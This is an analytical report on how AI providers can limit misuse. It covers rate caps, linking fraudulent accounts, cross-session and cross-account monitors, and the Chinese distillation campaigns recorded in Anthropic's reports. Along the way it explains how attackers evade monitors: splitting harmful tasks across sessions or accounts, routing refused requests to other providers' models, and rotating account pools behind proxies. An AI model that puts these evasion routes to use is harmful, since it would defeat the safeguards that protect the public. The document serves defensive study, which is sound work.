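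A cap that isn't tied to an account doesn't rise when an attacker adds accounts. For example, a social network can limit how many times a particular link is posted per hour across all accounts. Facebook also had global rate limits. Until it detected an attack, only those limits and the attacker's own resources held the attack back.

### Exchanges per account

The clearest figures on many accounts staying under a cap come from distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese AI labs, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and averaged about 670 exchanges per account.

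A coding agent used for legitimate work can easily make that many model calls. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected records of 43 developers' everyday use of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The median session had about 16 model calls, but the average was 84, and about 1% of sessions had more than 1,100. Each developer averaged about 8,300 calls over roughly eight months. If Anthropic's "exchange" means a user's prompt and everything the agent does in response, the comparison still holds, because the developers averaged about 900 prompts each.

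These developers did not make unusually many calls per session. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) cites a GitHub Copilot trace with 761 million calls in 13.5 million sessions, or about 56 per session.

Later disclosures allow the same calculation for other campaigns. The figures for Alibaba's spring campaign come from Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, and the other later figures come from Anthropic's September 2026 report. All the averages are approximate.

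| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs, February report | 16 million | 24,000 | Not given | 670 | Unknown |
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 1,150 | 26 |
| Alibaba, peak day | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 | 860 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 2,800 | 280 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 270 | 13 |
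| Moonshot, relayed requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 56 | 6 |

Alibaba's accounts averaged 26 exchanges a day over the spring campaign. The developers in Zhu and colleagues' study averaged about 35 calls a day, so a cap low enough to stop the average Alibaba account would also have stopped the average developer.

A cap looks more promising on the peak day. A daily limit of 200 exchanges per account would have cut that day's total from 3 million to 700,000. But Alibaba could have kept the full 3 million by spreading them over 15,000 accounts, and it had used more than 25,000 accounts in the spring.

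Averages can hide large differences between accounts. Suppose 1,000 of the 24,000 accounts in the February report made 13,700 exchanges each and the other 23,000 made 100 each. The average would still be about 670, but a cap of 5,000 exchanges per account would have blocked more than half of the traffic. The same cap would have blocked nothing if every account had made 670 exchanges.

The exchanges were spread unevenly across accounts. Moonshot made 3.4 million of them through "hundreds" of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 per account, while the remaining accounts averaged fewer than 600. Some accounts may also have handled more requests than these figures count, since at least one network mixed distillation with other customers' requests.

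### Capacity, price and harm

A provider may cap usage to keep its servers from overloading, to control how much a customer can spend, or to limit harm. Providers often describe all three as preventing abuse, but each calls for a different limit. OpenAI lists protection against "abuse or misuse" as a reason for its rate limits, and its example is an attacker who floods the API to disrupt the service. A limit that prevents flooding protects capacity but doesn't stop a customer who sends one request a minute for help with a break-in.

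The next table gives the standard limits that Anthropic and OpenAI published in late November 2026 for their strongest widely available models. Each limit applies to a whole organisation.

| Provider and tier | Model | Requests a minute | Tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Start | Fable 5.2 | 4,000 | 500,000 in, 100,000 out |
| Anthropic, Build | Fable 5.2 | 10,000 | 1.5 million in, 300,000 out |
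| Anthropic, Scale | Fable 5.2 | 13,000 | 4 million in, 800,000 out |
| OpenAI, Build | Astra | 5,000 | 1 million |
| OpenAI, Launch | Astra | 10,000 | 4 million |
| OpenAI, Grow | Astra | 15,000 | 40 million |

Several details suggest that these limits mainly reflect computing capacity. Anthropic's input limit doesn't count text that the model reads from its cache, a store of recently processed text that takes little computation to reuse. In the Claude sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, only about 4% of the input would have counted. There would be no reason to exempt the other 96% from a cap meant to limit harm. Both companies also restrict sudden increases in traffic. OpenAI advises customers who send a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes, even if they are below their other limits. Anthropic announced higher usage limits for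 Claude together with a deal for more computing power from SpaceX.

For an agent, the limits on tokens and money usually matter more than the limit on requests. The average model call in Zhu and colleagues' data added about 6,600 new input tokens and cost about 11 cents. At that size, the input limit in Anthropic's Start tier allows about 76 calls a minute, not 4,000. The tier's $500 monthly spending cap would run out after about 4,500 calls, or roughly an hour at full speed. (Prices vary by model, so this is only a rough guide.)

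That limits what one account can do, but 24,000 such accounts could make 108 million calls a month, almost seven times the total in Anthropic's February report. New accounts may start with lower limits, which would reduce this number, but it would still grow in proportion to the number of accounts.

### Few calls, lasting damage

Request counts work fairly well against spam because each message does a small and similar amount of harm. The harm from an agent's calls varies much more, since one call may read a file and the next may delete a company's database.

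A large attack can fit under the published rate limits. At its peak, the espionage group GTG-1002 made several requests a second, less than a tenth of what Anthropic's Start tier now allows.

Anthropic's September report describes an intruder who went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, agents did nearly all the work of extracting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic doesn't say how many requests either attack took, and agents on legitimate jobs can also run for hours.

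A high number of model calls may only reflect the kind of product the customer uses. Arya and colleagues found that Microsoft's Deep Research agent made an average of 9.4 model calls per user request, compared with 2.5 for its Enterprise Chat. About 89% of the agent's calls came without any new human input. A limit tuned to the chat product would constantly interrupt the research agent, even though making more calls doesn't make the agent more dangerous.

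Volume tracks harm better when each message reaches a victim. In April 2026 Anthropic found that an app studio in China was using Claude to run more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps. Over two weeks, these fake people sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 real users, who thought the service was entirely human. Even here, the number of people deceived is a better measure of harm than the number of messages, and an honest companion app might send just as many messages.

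### Caps on harmful actions

A provider could instead cap quantities that are closer to the harm. The examples of honest work in this table are illustrative.

| Quantity capped | Honest work that might reach a low cap | Status at AI providers |
|---|---|---|
| Requests rated high-risk | Biology research, security testing | In use |
| Blocked actions in a session | Cleaning up a server | In use |
| Outside systems the agent tries to enter | Testing many clients' security | Proposal |
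| New credentials used | Replacing a company's old passwords | Proposal |
| Money moved | Paying a month's invoices | Proposal |
| Irreversible actions per hour | Deleting expired records | Proposal |

OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a cap on high-risk requests. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 into risk levels, and an organisation that repeatedly reaches a high level gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue for a set time, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a similar rule for its models with the strongest hacking abilities. Customers can temporarily lose access if their suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, which OpenAI doesn't give. The limit on blocked actions in Anthropic's auto mode is a cap of this kind within a single session.

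Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each end user, so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole company. But OpenAI warns that a blocked user may open a new account with the same company. An attacker can then use multiple accounts again, this time with OpenAI's customer rather than with OpenAI.

A cap on the number of flagged requests penalises large customers, because more requests produce more false alarms. A provider could instead cap the share of requests that are flagged, but an attacker could lower that share by adding innocent requests. Using both caps, with a higher number allowed for well-established accounts, would reduce both problems but not remove them.

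The four proposals avoid some of this because they count an agent's actions even when no single one looks suspicious. Banks already limit how much a customer can withdraw or transfer in a day. For an AI provider, the difficulty is counting correctly. A research agent may read 500 websites in an afternoon, so the provider should count only systems that the agent tries to log in to or break into. It also has to work out which of those systems belong to the customer. When an agent deletes something, the provider may not be able to tell from the transcript whether a backup exists, and so whether the deletion is irreversible.

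Scripts also make an agent's actions hard to count. An agent can write a short program that tries a password on 10,000 machines, then run it with one tool call. A provider that counts tool calls would record one action. The provider would have to read the program to estimate its effects, and even then it might not know how many machines were on the list. The customer whose bank account or database the agent uses can often count more accurately, so some of these caps probably belong in the customer's own systems.

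### Buying time for detection

A velocity limit also caps the damage an account can do before the provider detects it. If detection takes time d, the attacker can perform at most N(B + rd) of the capped actions. The provider can reduce this maximum by lowering r or shortening d, and a low r gives slower detection methods time to work.

The agents that extracted 2,100 sets of login tokens took 34 hours, averaging about 62 sets an hour. Suppose the provider had capped each account at five new sets an hour, with no burst allowance, and had detected the attack after eight hours. A single account would have obtained 40 sets instead of almost 500. Without detection, however, an attacker with 13 accounts could still have obtained all 2,100 in 34 hours.

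Slowing an attack can also give engineers time to build a more accurate classifier. Stein and colleagues preferred a classifier with a 2% false-positive rate today to one with a 1% rate tomorrow if the attack would grow from 1,000 affected users to 100,000 in the meantime. If a cap keeps the attack from growing that fast, engineers have more reason to wait for the better classifier.

Limits on individual accounts don't stop an attack that keeps gaining accounts. Facebook's engineers describe a phishing attack that began with a small set of accounts and took over more as victims typed in their passwords. The system didn't detect it until the eighth hour. Each account could have stayed under its cap while the number of compromised accounts kept rising.

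Caps should work better when an honest customer's agent goes wrong, because nobody is opening new accounts to keep it running. A spending limit will eventually stop an agent stuck in a loop, and a limit on deletions might save most of a company's files, but any deletion limit above zero still allows at least one. When even one action would be too many, the customer needs to require approval every time. OpenAI in effect advises this for agents that do sensitive security work. It recommends checking each proposed tool call against what the customer has authorised, and pausing high-risk changes until a person approves them.

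## Linking accounts and tasks that belong together

A cap on each account does little against an attacker who has thousands of them. A provider that knew which accounts belonged together could apply one cap to the whole group. It could also read the accounts' work together, which matters when an attacker splits a task across several accounts.

Attackers can control what an account does much more easily than they can control the activity around it. The operator of a fake social network account can choose how many friend requests it sends, but not how many its friends send. Suppose 300 accounts sign up through one internet address in an afternoon. Any one of them could pass for a new member when viewed alone, but the other 299 signups reveal that it is fake.

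### Fake-account networks

Researchers call the members of such a network Sybil accounts. Many early detectors looked for them in the friendship graph, a map with a point for each account and a line for each friendship. Creating accounts is easy, but persuading real people to befriend them is slow, so a network of fakes should have few lines to accounts outside it. SybilGuard, which Xu and colleagues describe as typical of this approach, looks for that scarcity of lines. The social network Tuenti used a later system, SybilRank, to rank its users by how likely they were to be fake.

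The friendship graph is less reliable than this reasoning suggests. SybilGuard can accept many fake accounts, and one study that Xu and colleagues cite concluded that fake accounts don't form close-knit groups. The graph also helps little with compromised accounts, because their owners made real friends before the attacker took over.

Some detectors linked accounts by something other than friendship. EvilCohort grouped accounts that shared network resources such as internet addresses, and BotGraph built its graph from user activity. Both methods are therefore closer to what an AI provider could use.

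### Deep Entity Classification

Facebook's Deep Entity Classification, which Xu and colleagues described in 2021, counts almost anything connected to an account as a neighbour, including friends, groups, photos, devices and internet addresses. A direct feature is a property of one of these things, such as the age of an account or the number of people in a group. A deep feature, such as the average age of a user's friends, summarises a direct feature across an account's neighbours.

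The system summarises each direct feature across an account's neighbours. For numbers, the summaries include the mean, maximum and variance. For categories such as country, they include the number of different values and the share of the most common one. The system then does the same for the neighbours' neighbours. This produces more than 20,000 features per account, and an attacker would have to control a large part of the surrounding network to change many of them.

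Computing all this for billions of accounts takes a lot of processing, so the system looks at no more than 50 randomly chosen neighbours for each feature. It still used 0.7% of Facebook's computing power, but removing the abusive accounts it found saved more than that.

The engineers left out the direct features of the account under review because of problems with an experimental spam model. Spammers post links more often than other people, so the model learned to flag almost everyone who posted a link. Spammers could also have evaded it by putting the web address inside a photo.

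A model with 20,000 features needs many labelled examples, and good labels are slow to produce because a reviewer has to weigh hundreds of signals about each account. Facebook had 240,000 careful human labels for training. It also had more than 30 million rough labels for abusive accounts, which came from user reports, hand-written rules and known attacks. Experts checked a sample of the rough labels and found that 90 to 95% were right.

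Training therefore had two stages. In the first, a neural network used the rough labels to learn which patterns matter for four tasks at once: recognising fake, compromised, spamming and scamming accounts. Its last hidden layer condensed the 20,000 features into 32 numbers. In the second stage, a small set of decision trees took those 32 numbers as input and learned from the careful labels where to separate abusive accounts from legitimate ones.

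Xu and colleagues tested the system on accounts that had already passed Facebook's earlier checks, so these were the hardest cases.

| Model | AUC | Abusive accounts caught at 95% precision |
|---|---|---|
| The account's own behaviour | 0.81 | Never reached 95% precision |
| Neighbours, rough labels only | 0.89 | 22% |
| Neighbours, both training stages | 0.90 | 50% |

The second stage barely changed the AUC but more than doubled the share of abusive accounts caught at high precision. AUC covers every threshold, including many that Facebook couldn't use because they would flag far too many innocent people.

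The 95% precision may not hold for a realistic mix of accounts, because the test set contained equal numbers of abusive and innocent ones. If the figure comes directly from that mix, the system wrongly flagged about 2.6% of innocent accounts. If 5% of accounts were abusive, only about half of its flags would be right. In actual use its precision stayed at 97% or higher, so Facebook probably set a stricter threshold and caught less abuse. Judging by the accounts that experts labelled each day, the system removed about 27% of the abuse that Facebook's other defences had missed.

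An attacker could try to fool the system by making fake accounts befriend one another. Xu and colleagues argue that an isolated cluster is suspicious in itself, while a well-connected one picks up features from real accounts that the attacker doesn't control. The system could also flag innocent people because of who their friends are. However, one friendship with an abusive account isn't enough to get someone flagged, unanswered friend requests don't count, and anyone who is flagged can ask for a human review.

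The system works less well on accounts with few connections. Facebook could tolerate this because an account that reaches nobody does little harm there. But at an AI provider, an account with no visible links to others can do as much harm as any other.

### What replaces friendships at an AI provider

Providers have other evidence that accounts belong together. In February 2026 Anthropic traced distillation accounts to three AI labs, partly through internet addresses and request metadata (the technical details attached to each request). One lab's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Metadata from another lab's accounts matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Near-identical prompts also helped identify groups of accounts. A request can look harmless on its own but suspicious when hundreds of accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times.

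Each kind of link also has innocent explanations. Those in this table are illustrative.

| Link | What it may reveal | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same payment card | One person pays for all the accounts | An agency pays for several clients' projects |
| Same internet address | The accounts run from one place | An office, a university or a cloud host |
| Same device | One person operates the accounts | A shared computer in a laboratory |
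| Synchronised timing | One program hands out the work | Many companies schedule jobs on the hour |
| Near-identical prompts | One team wrote them | Popular agent software or a public template |

As with behavioural signals, the more rarely strangers share a trait, the more it raises the odds that two accounts sharing it have the same owner.

Suppose that 20% of pairs of accounts run by the same attacker share a payment card, but only one in a million pairs of unrelated accounts do. These figures are invented, but with them, a shared card multiplies the odds that two accounts belong to the same attacker by 200,000. If 80% of the attacker's pairs and 30% of unrelated pairs rent servers from the same cloud company, a shared cloud company multiplies those odds by less than three.

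Shared hosting is weak evidence that accounts belong together because agents usually run on rented servers, and a few large companies rent out most of them. Cloud companies also reassign IP addresses and can send many customers' traffic through a single address.

Even rare coincidences produce many false links when a provider compares every pair of accounts. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If one pair of strangers in a million shares some trait by chance, the provider will find 500,000 false links. Each link joins two accounts, so that is an average of one per account. The errors grow if the provider also follows links from account to account. In a network with random links, a single huge group starts to form once the average rises above one link per account, and the provider would treat the strangers in it as one actor. It therefore needs either a very rare shared trait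 or several independent ones before it joins two accounts.

Popular agent software creates another kind of false link. A coding agent typically sends the same long instructions with every user's requests, so requests from two unrelated customers can be mostly identical. A provider has to discount this shared text before comparing what the customers wrote themselves.

Detecting the software itself can also lead to mistaken bans. In January 2026 Anthropic tightened its defences against outside programs that imitate Claude Code. According to VentureBeat, some users were banned automatically after their accounts triggered abuse filters, and Anthropic called the bans an error and was reversing them. Developers can't control who else uses the same software, whereas Facebook users can decline a stranger's friend request.

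A correct link between accounts may lead to a supplier rather than the person behind the harm. Anthropic's September report describes an account whose operator logged in through proxies that a banned account farm had also used. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so the link identified the seller but did not show what each buyer wanted. Different AI labs also used the same proxy networks. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious proxy accounts to a specific organisation instead of banning them individually, which requires more evidence than a shared server.

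### Harm that builds up across one user's sessions

In the simplest kind of split task, an attacker uses a single account and starts a new session for each part of the job. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested this with two harmful jobs on nine models. Success averaged 18.7% when one request contained the whole job and 37.4% when each part had its own session, although a few models were no more vulnerable to the split version.

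Their detector, also called Magnet, keeps a list of the abilities each user has obtained from the assistant. Experts first break each type of attack into the abilities it requires. Phishing, for example, might require a form that captures passwords, an email template and hosting instructions. After every session, a language model reads what the assistant produced and identifies which of these abilities it provided. Magnet adds them to the user's list and flags the user once the list includes a set share of the abilities required for any one type of attack.

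The language model ignores the user's stated purpose, because anyone can claim to be a student or a film-maker. Repeated sessions add nothing to the list, and innocent sessions should add little.

In a test with 336 scenarios, Magnet caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for a monitor that judged each session separately. About 95% of Magnet's flags were right, almost the same as for the session monitor. A third detector, which picked out the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history and judged them together, caught 72.0%, so most of the improvement came from looking across sessions and only a little from the list of abilities.

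The test set was balanced between attacks and innocent use, so precision would be much lower on real traffic. Magnet also never removes a tick, so a web design agency could easily collect several in its first month by building a login form, writing customer emails and setting up hosting, for three different clients. A provider would probably have to let ticks expire, or check that the pieces fit together, such as a login page and an email that imitate the same bank.

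Magnet can find only attacks that experts have already broken down. It also tracks a single user ID, so an attacker could avoid it by opening more accounts. Isak and Dressman suggest adding up abilities by payment method, device or internet address instead, but they didn't test this.

### A monitor that reads across accounts

Brown and colleagues' monitor groups conversations by what they are about, so it works without information about who owns an account. The researchers call it an online stateful monitor. "Online" means that it produces a decision while the request is waiting, and "stateful" means that it keeps information about earlier requests. It processes each new request in five steps.

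1. **Score.** An ordinary monitor reads the conversation so far and rates how suspicious it is, from 0 to 1.
2. **Embed.** A second model turns the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. **Assign.** The system compares the embedding with the centre of every existing cluster of conversations. If e is the embedding and c is a cluster's centre, their similarity is the dot product e · c. The conversation joins the most similar cluster, or starts a new one if none is similar enough.
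4. **Accumulate.** The cluster stores its suspicious conversations, without duplicates, and ranks them by score. The system adds up the highest scores.
5. **Escalate.** If the total passes a threshold and enough separate conversations look suspicious, a second language model reads the new conversation together with the most suspicious earlier ones. It then allows or refuses the request. A high score on the new conversation alone can also trigger this step.

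Suppose the system refuses a single conversation at a score of 0.9 and escalates a cluster when its top five scores add up to at least 2 (both thresholds are invented). Five conversations that score 0.45 each would pass an ordinary monitor. If they are in the same cluster, their scores add up to 2.25 and the second model reads them together.

Weak evidence from several conversations can add up to strong evidence, as repeated flags on one account can, but only if the conversations belong together and each adds independent evidence.

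Clustering also keeps the system fast enough for live traffic. The system compares each new request only with the cluster centres, so the work grows with the number of clusters. Regrouping all earlier conversations after each request would take far more work, proportional to the square of their number. Brown and colleagues found almost no extra delay for about 99% of requests, because the second model rarely had to read anything.

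The researchers tested the monitor on simulated attacks in which agents on separate accounts each did part of a hacking task. They hid the attacks among harmless conversations from public records of coding and web agents. The next table compares their monitor with a standard one that reads a single conversation.

| Innocent conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Innocent conversations refused |
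|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100, looser thresholds | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100, looser thresholds | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

At a ratio of 100 to 1, the stateful monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns and the standard one caught 55%, while both refused 1.47% of innocent conversations. With looser thresholds, the stateful monitor caught 85% of campaigns with fewer than half as many false alarms as the standard one. It also caught attacks about 30% earlier, so the attacker got less done.

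Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as innocent traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show this clearly, because the false-positive rates differ between the two traffic levels. Real traffic probably has far more than 100 innocent conversations for each harmful one. Even at 100 to 1, 272 harmful conversations would come with 27,200 innocent ones, and a 1.47% false-positive rate would mean wrongly refusing about 400 of those.

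The simulation also leaves out the difficulty providers face in telling attackers from authorised testers, whose conversations would probably fall into the same clusters. The harmful tasks were hacking exercises, and most of the innocent conversations were about ordinary programming or web tasks, so the monitor mainly had to tell security work from other work.

While six testers spent two months trying to beat the monitor, it unexpectedly caught many ordinary jailbreaks as well. People developing a jailbreak try variations of it, often from new accounts, and the variations end up close together.

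### Innocent groups that look like campaigns

Ordinary customers also do similar things at the same time. A class asks about the same homework, and a company's scripts send one template from several accounts. Khilar (2026) argues in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* that a provider looking at prompts alone can detect a campaign only if it stands out more than the most distinctive innocent group that week.

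Khilar derives a simple limit from this. Let π be the share of weeks in which some innocent group behaves exactly like the campaign, and let α be the share of innocent weeks in which the provider will accept a false alarm. Then:

chance of detecting the campaign ≤ α / π

If an innocent group that sends the same kind of text as the campaign appears in 20% of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, a monitor that reads only prompts has at most a 5% chance of detecting the campaign. A better language model wouldn't raise that limit, because the text doesn't distinguish the campaign from the innocent group.

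The experiments used public records of real chatbot conversations and treated each internet address as an account. Khilar inserted 50 accounts that worked together on distillation but were each no busier than a typical user. Detectors that compared accounts caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100% of previously unseen weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In an earlier round of tests, monitors that checked each account separately caught almost none.

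This is good evidence that linking accounts can reveal activity that isn't visible in individual accounts, but the conditions were favorable. The 50 accounts made up at least 14% of all the accounts in view, whereas they would be only 0.05% of 100,000 accounts. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms acceptably low. In the larger populations, the main difficulty was picking out the right accounts, since the true group would still have scored as suspicious if the detector had found it.

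Innocent testing looked just like distillation in Khilar's simulation. When a simulated team ran a standard set of maths problems from three or ten accounts, one detector raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks. Innocent coordination also roughly doubled between two periods of the same records, so a provider would have to keep measuring it.

Prompts are much more useful when combined with payment and network links. When Khilar's method started with 30% of a campaign's accounts already known, it found 96 to 100% of all the campaign's accounts. That result is optimistic because it assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size and had ideal thresholds. But it suggests that providers could first use a shared card or device to identify a few accounts, then use similar prompts to find the rest.

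Resellers are harder to find this way. Their accounts pass on real customers' requests, and much of that traffic is ordinary, so the text may not look unusual. Payment details and network addresses may then be the only useful links between accounts.

### Campaigns that use several providers

Every method so far depends on the provider seeing most of the campaign. The Chinese studio behind the fake dating profiles used Claude for the conversations, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to make profile pictures. Anthropic notes that Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play product, and that no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money.

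Some actors switch providers only when a model refuses a request or is likely to. In the same report, Anthropic describes a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to several companies' models. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model. Anthropic would therefore see the milder part of a project, and the competitor would see the rest without the context that made it worrying.

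Isak and Dressman expect that attackers would do even better by sending each part of a job to the model least likely to refuse it, though they didn't test this. Clustering at one company can't recover the parts sent to other companies. Companies can recover some of what's missing by exchanging warning signs. In February, Anthropic confirmed some of its attributions with partners who had seen the same actors.

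### The privacy cost of comparing customers

A provider can't compare today's request with last week's unless it has kept something from last week. This was the reason for Anthropic's 30-day storage rule. In its account of the replacement system, the company wrote that effective detection requires data that "can be correlated across time and accounts". Under the June 2026 policy, customers who wanted zero data retention had to stay on older models. A hospital or law firm might want zero retention because it has promised its clients that nobody else will keep their documents.

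Comparing accounts could reveal one customer's work to another even if the provider stores everything safely. In Brown and colleagues' design, a language model may read one customer's conversation next to a competitor's. The answer to one person's request also depends on what other people have asked, so someone could in principle send carefully chosen requests and learn from the refusals what others are working on. Khilar warns that pooling users' prompts can open such side channels.

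The newer designs for private monitoring reduce the first problem but make linking harder. If each customer holds its own data and automated systems scan it there, the scan can connect that customer's sessions. But some information has to leave the customer's storage to connect those sessions with another customer's. An embedding reveals less than the full text, but it has to preserve much of the meaning for clustering to work.

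Payment, sign-up and network links don't have this problem, because a provider can compare them without keeping any prompts. They also remain available when an attacker hides behind a privacy service. The virology platform sent its traffic through a zero-retention service, which hid the content. Anthropic discovered the platform only because an automated check blocked one request for help with a grant application, and investigators then followed the account's connections.

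## How attackers adapt, and what slows them

Banning a linked network of accounts often doesn't end a campaign, because its operators can open new accounts and change whatever gave them away. Stein and colleagues point out that spammers want to hide what they're doing from the model, so a model that catches them today may stop working once they react to it. In most uses of machine learning, the people who produce the data have no reason to hide anything. People who search the web, for example, are happy for the search engine to learn what they want.

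### Facebook's four-phase cycle

The Facebook engineers divide this contest into four phases, which repeat for as long as the attacker keeps trying.

| Phase | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | The attack runs and nobody has detected it | Attacker |
| Detect | Facebook knows about the attack but is still building a response | Attacker |
| Defence | The response works, so the attack fails | Defender |
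| Mutate | The attacker has noticed and is looking for a way around the response | Defender |

It may seem odd to say that the defender controls the mutate phase, when the attacker is the one doing the work. But the attack earns nothing during that time, and the defender's choice of response largely determines how long the workaround takes. The defender tries to shorten the attack and detect phases and lengthen the other two:

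share of time the attack works = (attack + detect) / (attack + detect + defence + mutate)

Suppose an attack runs unnoticed for six days and Facebook needs one more day to respond. The attacker takes two days to notice and five to find a workaround. The attack then works for 7 days out of every 14. (These durations are invented.)

Stein and colleagues describe a phishing attack on Facebook. Phishers used stolen accounts to send messages with predictable subject lines to hundreds of the owners' friends. Facebook filtered the messages by their text and volume, so the phishers added stray punctuation, formatting code and images, and spread the messages over more channels. Facebook then used spam reports, IP addresses and the strange formatting itself to detect the messages. The phishers needed proxies around the world and botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, to get past the IP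 address checks. Facebook defeated this attack, but similar ones kept appearing.

### Speed, secrecy and cost

The engineers' first lesson is to respond quickly, even with an imperfect classifier. They preferred a classifier with a 2% false-positive rate today to one with a 1% rate tomorrow, because the attack would have reached another 99,000 users by then. Training data also goes out of date as the attack changes, and engineers who spend another day on one attack delay their response to others.

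Whether the faster classifier is better also depends on how many innocent users it checks. If it checks a million, it wrongly flags 10,000 more than the slower one would, but it could protect 99,000 people from the attack. If it checks 100 million, it wrongly flags a million more. An AI provider looking for rare misuse is often closer to the second case, so the faster classifier should trigger only reversible responses.

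Facebook also hid some of its responses to lengthen the defence phase. A suspected phisher could still see their own messages on the site, but the intended victims couldn't. The phisher might keep sending messages for days without realising that nobody was receiving them, whereas an error message would have revealed the problem at once.

The remaining lesson is to use features that are hard for attackers to change. Rewording a message takes almost no effort, whereas sending it from a different internet address used to take some. But features can become easier to change. Facebook's earlier phishing classifiers relied heavily on internet addresses and the distance between successive logins, and attackers learned to log in through proxies and botnets. By 2026, distillers were routinely running their accounts through residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections.

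Facebook's Deep Entity Classification applied this lesson by judging accounts mainly by their connections. Xu and colleagues saw no signs that attackers were adapting to these features during their evaluation, but it covered only one month. The sellers in the earlier study of Twitter accounts held accounts for a median of 31 days before selling them, so a month might not cover even one generation of fake accounts.

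### The February 2026 distillation campaigns

The best public record of this cycle at AI providers comes from distillation. AI labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation becomes illicit when a competitor does it in breach of the provider's terms, often through fake accounts. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) explained to the US Senate that the volume of high-quality training data is a major factor in how advanced a model becomes, and distillation can produce such data automatically. A distiller needs a great many exchanges with the model, so it has to keep coming back after each ban.

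In February 2026 Anthropic named the three Chinese labs behind the 16 million exchanges: MiniMax with more than 13 million, Moonshot with 3.4 million and DeepSeek with 150,000. All three targeted Claude's strongest skills, such as coding and using tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide, to help train another model, and write out reasoning that might have led to a finished answer.

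Anthropic identified each lab from different evidence. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, and technical details in the requests led to specific researchers. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise, but its request details matched its senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic combined technical evidence with timing that fitted the company's public product plans.

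Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs bought it from resellers. The resellers ran what Anthropic calls "hydra clusters", large networks of fraudulent accounts spread across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms. One reseller managed more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. One shop charged $2.10 to $40 each for verified accounts on other platforms. At those prices, replacing all 20,000 would cost between $42,000 and $800,000, a modest sum for a company that trains large AI models.

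The distillers also reacted quickly to product changes. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

### Doubts about the accusations

Anthropic's announcement describes the kinds of evidence behind its attributions but doesn't include the underlying records. Its partners confirmed some of the attributions, which is useful support, though they may also compete with the accused labs.

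Some observers questioned Anthropic's motives. According to TechInformed, the RAND political scientist Austin Horng-En Wang suggested that the company might be building a case against Chinese firms acquiring more chips. Anthropic argued in the same announcement that the attacks strengthened the case for export controls. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had recently paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. These are fair reasons to read the announcement sceptically, but they don't show whether the accounts were fake.

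It is also unclear how much the distillers gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that they collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. For comparison, one training set for the open model Olmo 3 had 20 billion. But the article calls quantity a crude measure, because adding a stronger model's answers to the training data sometimes makes the student model worse. Sokhansanj's *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict AI models further.

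Companies outside China also distill their competitors' models. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls the practice standard in the industry and says using closed APIs for it has long been a grey area. It lists Elon Musk's xAI among the companies that have distilled from OpenAI. That weakens the argument that distillation itself is an attack, but it does less to excuse stolen cards and false identities. A provider has good reason to act against those whatever its customers do with the answers.

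### From more accounts to better tricks

The campaigns continued after Anthropic's February announcement and the bans that came with it. By September 2026 Anthropic had found further campaigns by seven Chinese labs, and it gave minimum counts of exchanges for five of them.

| Lab | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
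| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count given |

The September counts add up to about 190 million, almost 12 times the February total. Some of that increase may come from better detection, since Anthropic can count only the traffic it recognises.

Alibaba had prepared for bans and quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000. It had already done the work of the mutate phase in Facebook's cycle, so the ban delayed it only briefly. Its traffic never exceeded 3 million exchanges a day, so it must have been active on at least 50 of the 92 days from May to July.

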